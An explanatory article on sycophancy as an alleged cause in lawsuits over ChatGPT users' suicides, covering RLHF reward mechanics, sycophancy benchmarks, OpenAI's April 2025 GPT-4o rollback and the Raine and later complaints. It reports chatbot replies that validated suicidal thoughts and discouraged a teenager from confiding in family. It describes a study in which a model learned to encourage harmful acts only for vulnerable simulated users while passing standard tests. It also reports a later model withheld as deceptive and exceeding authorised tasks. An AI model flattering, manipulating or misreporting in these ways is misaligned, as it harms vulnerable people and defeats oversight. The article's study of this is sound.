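# Sycophancy as an alleged cause of harm in chatbot suicide and self-harm cases

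## What sycophancy is and how training on human feedback produces it

Since August 2025, several families have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the suicides of relatives who had confided in the chatbot. The complaints, the best known of which comes from the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine, allege that ChatGPT affirmed suicidal thoughts because OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval. This allegation combines three claims, each of which could be true without the next: that training made the model agreeable, that its agreeableness produced the replies in these cases, and that the replies contributed to the harm.

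### Sycophancy and social sycophancy

In research on language models, sycophancy means a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user when accuracy or the user's interests call for something else. A model that agrees with a user who is right is not sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore judge first whether the user's claim holds up, and count agreement as a failure only where it does not.

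Social sycophancy concerns a person's feelings, self-image or conduct rather than factual claims. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term and a benchmark for measuring it. The paper defines social sycophancy as excessively protecting the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. The benchmark covers four forms. A model may validate an emotion or outlook even when doing so is harmful, hedge when the user needs clear advice, accept the premise of a question without probing it (called "framing"), or take the user's side in a quarrel whichever side the user is on. The lawsuits mostly concern social sycophancy. A person in despair is usually voicing a judgement about his or her own life that no reference work can settle.

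Specialists don't fully agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while behaviours that defer to or comfort the user only through tone or omission averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Experts may therefore disagree about whether a transcript full of warm, gentle replies is sycophantic or just polite.

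### Four things that are not sycophancy

Acknowledging a person's pain is easy to confuse with sycophancy. Suppose a man writes that he lost his job in the spring, wakes up ashamed every day, and has concluded that his family would be happier without him. A chatbot could answer, "Months of shame like that sound exhausting, and I'm glad you told me. I don't agree that your family would be happier without you, and losing a job doesn't show that. Are you thinking about suicide? If you are, please call a crisis line or someone you trust now." This invented answer acknowledges his shame while disagreeing with his conclusion about his family. A sycophantic answer might open with the same sympathy and then go along with his belief.

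Automated tests have trouble distinguishing warmth from sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a later evaluation method, objects that *ELEPHANT* counts warmth towards sycophancy. *FIGS* constructed deliberately cold replies that passed the *ELEPHANT* scorers, but most of these failed its own test of whether a reply gives an appropriate amount of validation.

Supplying dangerous information is a separate failure from sycophancy, and either can occur without the other. A model can answer a hazardous factual question without endorsing anything the user believes, or it can endorse the user's hopelessness and supply no facts. Safeguard degradation, the weakening of a model's safety behaviour as a conversation grows long, is also distinct from sycophancy. A model that offers a crisis line in the first hour and omits it in the tenth may not have agreed with anything the user said in between. A developer may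 also write a rule telling the model to stay in a conversation about self-harm. A model that keeps talking because of that rule is following an instruction, and the developer could change its behaviour by rewriting the rule. Several of these can contribute to one bad reply, and a transcript alone will seldom show which.

### How a slight bias becomes a habit

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. They then give it supervised training, in which it learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. Next, human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Because people cannot rate every answer a chatbot will produce, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives any answer a score, called the reward signal. In the last stage, reinforcement learning,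 the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model as it was before this stage. The steps from the human comparisons onwards are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

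P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as A's lead grows. Developers use the formula to find the scores that best fit the choices raters made.

Training on human feedback can turn a slight preference for agreement among raters into a much stronger tendency to agree in the model. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, and raters compare two answers that are equally good except that A agrees with the user and B corrects the mistake. If raters choose A 55% of the time, a reward model fitted to their choices scores A higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. In the standard idealised account of reinforcement learning, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × 0.20), where β is how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. A model that agreed with such beliefs 20% of the time before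 training would agree about 23% of the time at β = 1, 41% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10.

By the same arithmetic, raters who favour correction by 55 to 45 would push the model away from agreement with equal force. The result also depends heavily on how often the model agreed to begin with. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% at β = 10.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. Under light training pressure, agreement with false beliefs rises when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Agreement may not rise even if raters prefer it in most comparisons, because a few large wins for correction can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement. Under heavy pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase agreement.

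They also tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They used many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the best-scoring reply from larger batches made agreement more common, and on the rest it made agreement rarer. So the mechanism is real, but the correcting replies scored higher on most of the questions tested. The questions covered trivia and common misconceptions, which are very different from a conversation about suicide.

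### What raters and users reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophantic behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. To look for its source, they analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although any single feature changed the chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. They then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

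Paid workers compared those 15,000 pairs, rating replies in their own conversations with a model. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when people rate answers to their own messages, because they tend to reward agreement with their own beliefs. Users who click thumbs-up are also rating answers to their own messages. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already explored an extreme case of training on user feedback. The researchers trained a small safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some of these users wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and rewarded encouragement. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. When the researchers cut such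 users to 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference from the original model.

That result matters to the lawsuits because a chatbot can score well on average while seriously harming a few people. But the experiment shows only what could happen. No real person took part, another language model supplied the approval, and the researchers designed the simulated vulnerable users to reward bad advice.

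Evidence on real human preferences shows a milder bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers from three large collections of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection rated by paid workers, 8.6 in one built from ordinary users' votes, and 1.5 in one designed to sample people across five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also occurred where agreement was appropriate. A notable exception was in the ordinary users' votes, where the gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For the same kind of claim, the gap was slightly negative in the five-country collection. Who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge seem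 to matter at least as much as any general human taste for flattery.

Cheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison for social sycophancy. In advice conversations, validation appeared in 38% of preferred answers and 33% of rejected ones, and the gap for hedging was about the same size. They found no significant difference in how often the answers accepted the user's framing. This counts against the simplest reading of the lawsuits, because going along with a despairing conclusion is closer to accepting the user's framing than to offering sympathy.

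### How sycophantic the models were

*ELEPHANT* provides figures for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model launched in May 2024 and blamed in the complaints. Cheng and colleagues put the same questions to 11 models and compared the replies with answers written by people. One set of questions contained general requests for advice. Another came from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly, and included only posts where readers had decided that the poster had. For the last measure, the researchers described each conflict twice, once from each side, and counted how often a model told both sides they were not at fault.

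| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Mean of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, general advice | +56 | +44 | +50 |
| Hedging, general advice | +78 | +32 | +63 |
| Accepting the framing, general advice | +34 | +22 | +28 |
| Validation, poster at fault | +76 | +45 | +50 |
| Hedging, poster at fault | +87 | +25 | +57 |
| Accepting the framing, poster at fault | +34 | +41 | +34 |
| Clearing both sides of one conflict | 40% | 22% | 48% |

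Figures with a plus sign are percentage points above the human answers. GPT-4o validated and hedged more than the average model, most of all with people others had judged to be in the wrong. The version tested dates from November 2024, so the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew as too flattering cannot have caused these scores. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and claimed it had reduced sycophancy. GPT-5 hedged far less than GPT-4o but more often accepted the framing of posters at fault.

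None of these prompts tested how a model handles suicidal thoughts, and each called for a single reply. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic suggesting that sycophancy is more common in longer, more contested exchanges. Anthropic's model Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Results also depend on whether researchers use the ordinary chat interface or the programming interface, as they commonly do. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies from the two on the same 1,000 Reddit posts. The people in the lawsuits used the chat interface, so a benchmark run through the programming interface is an imperfect guide to the replies they saw.

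### The objection that agreement comes earlier

Human comparisons are used late in training, so a model may already be agreeable before any rater sees it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly on three families of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training.

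Every copy was tested on three sycophancy benchmarks, including *ELEPHANT*. On the *ELEPHANT* measures, the pretrained models scored between 41 and 53%. They scored between 75 and 84% after training on supervised examples, and between 74 and 88% after training on preferences. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine pairings of model and benchmark, by 4.2 percentage points on average. There were between 7 and 43 supervised examples for every preference example.

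These results are the strongest evidence against treating approval as the main cause of sycophancy. Before they appeared, 88.7% of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues agreed that RLHF or preference learning was the primary cause. The results do not contradict the mathematics, though, because reinforcement learning multiplies whatever odds it starts from, and supervised examples may set those odds high.

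It is uncertain how far the finding applies to GPT-4o. The models tested are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference stages did not repeatedly train them on live users' reactions. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger commercial models wrote many of the supervised examples. Those models had been through preference training, so human approval may have shaped the examples indirectly. In all three families, the answers marked as preferred also leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, by a measure taken from the models' internal activity.

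Some agreement does not come from the raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models, without further training.

Yang and colleagues argue that if supervised training examples cause most of the sycophancy, responsibility shifts from users' tastes to the developer's choice of data. A plaintiff's claim that OpenAI's training made GPT-4o agreeable could still hold in that case. The narrower claim that training on users' approval made it agreeable requires evidence about GPT-4o itself, and OpenAI has not published the intermediate versions that outsiders would need to run the same test.

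## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and OpenAI's explanation

The best public evidence about GPT-4o's training comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released a version of the model, withdrew it within days for being too agreeable, and published two explanations.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better-timed saving of memories (details about a user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next), and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users quickly noticed the changes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes complaints that ChatGPT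 was telling people they were geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports of ChatGPT endorsing users' decisions to stop taking medication. One of these users also described hearing radio signals through the walls.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge published the edits, which removed an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

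The update was in use for less than a week. Adam Raine had died before it came out, so it cannot explain the replies he received. The update matters to his parents' case because of what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o's training, and because the versions before and after it may also have been sycophantic.

### The cause OpenAI gave

In a short first post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave) and is liked by users. The April update combined several changes intended, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One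 change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how that can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose a user says he plans to cut off his brother after one argument. A candid reply asks what happened and suggests waiting a week, while a flattering reply praises him for knowing his worth. Each reply's total reward is its primary score plus *w* times its approval score, where *w* is the weight the developer gives to approval.

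| Reply | Primary score | Approval score | Total at *w* = 0.25 | Total at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Flattering | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

On the primary score alone, the candid reply leads by 0.15, but the flattering reply scores higher overall once *w* passes 0.375. In the idealised account of reinforcement learning given earlier, with β = 10, a model that flattered this user half the time before training would do so 18% of the time after training on the primary score alone, and 62% of the time with approval added at *w* = 0.5.

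Two changes can also combine to make the flattering reply win when neither would do so alone. At *w* = 0.25, the candid reply still leads by 0.05. Suppose another change, perhaps in the training data, adds 0.10 to the flattering reply's score. With that change alone, the candid reply would also lead by 0.05. With both changes, the flattering reply wins. This fits OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually.

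OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no weights, scores or comparison with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal removed. Its staff stressed different causes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Some of the flattery may therefore have come from a written instruction.

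It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. Commenting on OpenAI's fuller post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be training on the ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI had said in its first post that learning from thumbs ratings was part of how it ordinarily shapes its models.

Users' approval can influence a model even without a reward signal like the one used in April 2025, because a developer can make several versions and release the one people like best. When OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update in August 2024, the main benefit it cited was that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version. So the claim that approval shaped GPT-4o does not depend entirely on the April reward signal.

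### Why testing missed it

OpenAI's tests before releasing the update included offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that a competitor, Anthropic, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide.

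The company then ran A/B tests, in which a developer gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the version staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's measures in these tests included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data it had just used to train the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the result was weak evidence that the model served users better.

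The only warning came from people who tried the model. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt it was slightly off but had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report in the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model, HH, too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Times relied partly on unnamed employees, and OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague. The disagreement matters because failing to look for sycophancy is different from launching the model after staff had identified it.

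According to both accounts, OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call", and Willison considered it the company's biggest mistake. A sycophancy test might not have changed the decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for not having one, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asked what such a test would have shown.

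### What OpenAI conceded

On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had aimed to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". It said such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. It added that memory can worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. OpenAI also admitted that it had not made people's use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" a primary focus.

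OpenAI did not say in either post that the update had injured any particular user. Its concession about mental health was about what sycophantic behaviour can do, and it mentioned suicide only when listing the topics of its safety tests. It also did not call earlier versions of GPT-4o sycophantic. It described the restored version as more balanced, but acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

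### Whether the restored version was sycophantic too

OpenAI replaced the April update, which staff called HH, with a version from late March, called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the versions OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meant when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, before HH existed, the company had already received odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

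Tests also suggest that GPT-4o was sycophantic both before the April update and after its rollback. Its high *ELEPHANT* scores came from the November 2024 version, months before the update. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface after GPT-5's release, well after the rollback. Another language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose delusions or pseudoscience in 20-turn conversations. Human graders marked every reply for sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. GPT-4o showed three times as much of this behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity.

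No published test compares GG directly with HH, so it is unknown how much of the problem the rollback removed. OpenAI also adjusted GG's system prompt after the rollback. The graders in the study agreed only moderately, and none of the conversations was designed around suicidal thoughts. Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model accessed through the same programming interface two months apart behaved in opposite ways, so a test of GPT-4o in one month may not show how it behaved in another. Still, the evidence fits much better with GPT-4o being sycophantic before April and becoming worse that month than with a fault that began and ended within a week.

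### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to run trials with volunteers before some releases and to publish fuller notes on each update. Georgetown Law observed that by late July OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

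OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the new model in August, reported measurements of sycophancy. OpenAI had scored replies for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal in training to reduce it directly. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

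Outside tests are a useful check because a model trained to lower a score may partly learn to satisfy the scorer. These tests provide evidence of a real but incomplete improvement. Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still unlikely to push back. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared many companies' models by release date and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. It also found that every model gave users more reasons for their position than against it.

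OpenAI made further changes that were more relevant to people in crisis. In October 2025, it updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported in an *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that the update had reduced by 65 to 80% the responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. According to its release notes, the Model Spec was also revised to have models acknowledge a distressed person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas.

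Many users did not want a less agreeable chatbot. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

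OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had become so attached to the model that they tried to build replacements. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the preference for GPT-4o's warmth had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users' approval therefore continued to influence ChatGPT's manner after the April rollback, although OpenAI was by then also measuring sycophancy and training against it.

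In April 2025 OpenAI declined to stop a launch over a model's behaviour, but it has since held back at least one major model for that reason. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, telling Ray that the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope users had authorised and at reporting honestly what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The reported reasons for the cancellation were deception and exceeding authorised tasks, not sycophancy.

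## What the Raine and November 2025 complaints say, and OpenAI's defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after their son Adam died. Their lawyers, Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project, set out the case in *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025). Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. His parents allege that GPT-4o became his closest confidant and validated whatever he expressed, including his most self-destructive thoughts.

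### Sycophancy among the alleged defects

The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI designed five features to make users dependent: a memory that stores personal details, a human-like manner, "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", prompts to keep talking, and constant availability. In the passage on legal design defects, they allege conflicting instructions that kept the model from recognising suicide planning, the lack of an automatic cut-off like the one OpenAI used for copyright requests, and features meant to maximise engagement. That passage doesn't name sycophancy, which matters legally as one of the engagement features.

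The lawyers quote OpenAI's rollback post as evidence of sycophancy. The post said GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and they present this as an admission about the model Adam used. But OpenAI was describing the April update, which it began releasing thirteen days after Adam died on 11 April.

The Raines therefore need other evidence that GPT-4o was sycophantic between September 2024 and April 2025. The *ELEPHANT* scores and Altman's remark about more than one update both suggest it was, and Adam's last conversations probably took place on the late-March version that OpenAI later restored. But none of this shows how the model treated a suicidal teenager, so the Raines have to rely heavily on the transcripts.

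### Which replies were agreement

The replies in the complaint fail in different ways, and agreement accounts for only some of them.

| Alleged exchange | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| In December 2024 Adam wrote that the possibility of suicide calmed him. ChatGPT presented this as common among anxious people. | Agreement |
| In early 2025 he asked about suicide methods, and ChatGPT supplied details. | Information |
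| On 24 March, after an attempt, he wrote that he would do it one day. ChatGPT replied that it wouldn't try to talk him out of his feelings. | Agreement and failure to escalate |
| On 27 March he described a hard conversation with his mother. ChatGPT advised him not to open up to her for now. | Isolation |
| The same day he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave one. | Isolation, by disagreeing |
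| On 4 April he sent photographs of injuries and then played them down. ChatGPT gave first-aid advice but backed off. | Failure to escalate, partly through agreement |

Backing off when a user objects is sycophancy in the ordinary sense. It is harder to say whether the replies that gave Adam information were sycophantic. He got past at least one refusal by giving an innocent reason for his question, and a model that doesn't question such a reason is accepting the user's framing. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT had suggested the excuse.

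The exchange about the sign is the hardest to explain as sycophancy. Adam was proposing something that might have saved him, and a model that just agreed with users would have encouraged it. ChatGPT instead urged him to make their conversation the first place where someone "actually sees you". The Raines attribute this to a design that displaced his family to keep him engaged. One could define sycophancy broadly enough to include the reply, since it flattered the relationship and echoed his earlier hurt that his mother hadn't noticed he was in trouble. But the term would then apply to almost any ingratiating reply, including one that opposed what the user wanted. The complaint also omits words from the middle of the reply, so the full message might read differently.

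Other replies pushed back. On 10 March, ChatGPT told Adam that what he described was suicidal ideation and that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. When he later said several times that he intended to end his life, it each time gently suggested he seek help and then continued the conversation.

The failure to escalate also involved software other than the chatbot. According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but gave the last photograph he sent a self-harm risk of 0%. They say no flag ended a conversation. Training a chatbot on users' approval cannot explain why a separate classifier missed an image or why OpenAI didn't act on its warnings.

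### The turn to the Model Spec

In October 2025 the Raines filed Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, which keeps the allegations about sycophancy and adds a long argument that OpenAI deliberately removed a protection. According to the Raines, guidelines dating from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec. Under the Spec, models were to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". The revision of 12 February 2025 repeated that rule and, the Raines allege, moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

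In the amended complaint, the lawyers dropped the original's description of the Model Spec as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". They also extended the paragraph on causation, which now ends with the allegation that GPT-4o "never changed the topic or quit the conversation".

The new theory helps the plaintiffs because it rests on a written rule that OpenAI chose, with a date and a text, whereas a learned tendency to agree has to be inferred from training that outsiders cannot inspect. The theory is weaker at explaining the content of the alleged replies. A rule against leaving the conversation can explain why ChatGPT kept talking to Adam, but not why it discouraged him from seeking help or affirmed his hopelessness. The February 2025 rules also said that models must not encourage or enable self-harm and should avoid "normalizing harmful behavior", so many of the alleged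 replies broke the Model Spec.

Edelson PC tries to close this gap by arguing that the rules produced a three-step pattern in which ChatGPT acknowledged the emotion, reassured the user and continued the conversation. But the rules' example of reassurance was praise for reaching out. Learned agreement would better explain reassurance that endorsed despair. The two theories are therefore more compatible than the amended complaint's change of emphasis suggests, since the rules would have kept the conversation going while sycophancy shaped what ChatGPT said in it.

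The old rule may also have been narrower than the Raines claim. The 2022 text they quote covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That would plausibly include Adam's questions about methods, but less clearly a boy writing that he felt hopeless. The amended complaint also keeps a passage from the original saying that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had abolished that rule.

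In the first draft of the Model Spec, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from earlier training guidelines. It intended researchers and data labellers to follow the document when producing data for RLHF. GPT-4o launched five days later, so the launch version can't have learned from the finished text, though later versions may have. Training the model this way also makes it harder to distinguish a rule from a learned habit. If labellers reward replies that make people feel heard, the model learns the rule through the same process that can make it sycophantic.

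The Raines point out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after the February revision. His crisis was deepening over the same months, so the timing is weak evidence that the revision caused the increase.

### Safeguard degradation

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that described a different weakness. The amended complaint quotes the post's statement that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", even for users who mention suicidal intent.

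The Raines treat this statement as an admission that OpenAI knew of a defect in ordinary use, but they also call the emphasis on long conversations "a distraction" from the removal of the refusal rule. They add that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange. If the transcripts confirm this, degradation can't be the whole explanation, because there was no early safeguard to degrade.

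Both versions of the complaint cite OpenAI's GPT-5 system card as evidence of degradation. GPT-4o scored 100% on a single-prompt test of requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on a test using conversations of several turns. The tests also used different prompts, so length alone may not account for the 26.5-point gap. Still, the perfect score on isolated questions poorly predicted performance in longer conversations. The result provides little evidence about sycophancy, because the category concerns instructions rather than agreement with a user's despair.

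### The seven complaints of November 2025

Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two groups behind the Raine complaint, joined with the Social Media Victims Law Center to bring seven further suits in California on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin brought the other three, alleging psychological harm to themselves. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the ages of those who died, taken from a later court filing.

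| Person | Age | Died | Central allegations about ChatGPT's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | 11 April 2025 | Validation, information, isolation |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | June 2025 | Information about a method |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | July 2025 | Affirmation during a final conversation lasting hours, and distance from family |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | August 2025 | Information, and no alert after he disclosed a plan |
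| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | August 2025 | Reinforcement of delusional beliefs |

Nobody in the table died while the April update was in use. The four besides Adam died at least a month after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The update could still have affected earlier conversations, most likely Ceccanti's, since his wife told The New York Times that he became convinced in April that ChatGPT was sentient. But he kept using ChatGPT after the rollback, and the replies nearest his death came from other versions. Brooks's weeks of conversation about a supposed mathematical discovery took place in May, also after the rollback.

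In their petition to group the cases, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the cases involved the same product "(and even version)". The cases share only the name GPT-4o. OpenAI changed the model several times between Adam's first conversations and the August deaths, so proof that one version was sycophantic won't automatically apply to another case.

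The petition's description of sycophancy also matches the Raine complaint word for word. Tech Justice Law blames a "manipulative, humanlike design" for Shamblin's death and repeats the sentence on its pages about Enneking and Lacey. The repeated wording reflects how the lawyers understand the cases, but it isn't separate evidence about each person. The individual allegations vary much more. ChatGPT's agreement with users is central to the claims about Ceccanti and the three survivors, whose false beliefs it allegedly affirmed, and prominent in the claims about Shamblin. The most serious allegations in the Lacey and Enneking cases don't depend on flattery.

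### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT and that he had other serious risk factors. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI accused the family's lawyers of quoting selectively and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

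The Raines' own filing supports part of OpenAI's defence. It reproduces a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That makes it implausible that ChatGPT created his suicidal thoughts, but it leaves open whether ChatGPT's replies made them worse or made him more likely to act.

The Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT often suggested help, but they object to what it said next. A hundred referrals would be roughly one for every four messages the moderation system flagged, but we can't tell from the total whether they came at the most dangerous moments or whether the sentences that followed undermined them. The Raines' count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam, has a similar problem because it would include every warning and hotline referral.

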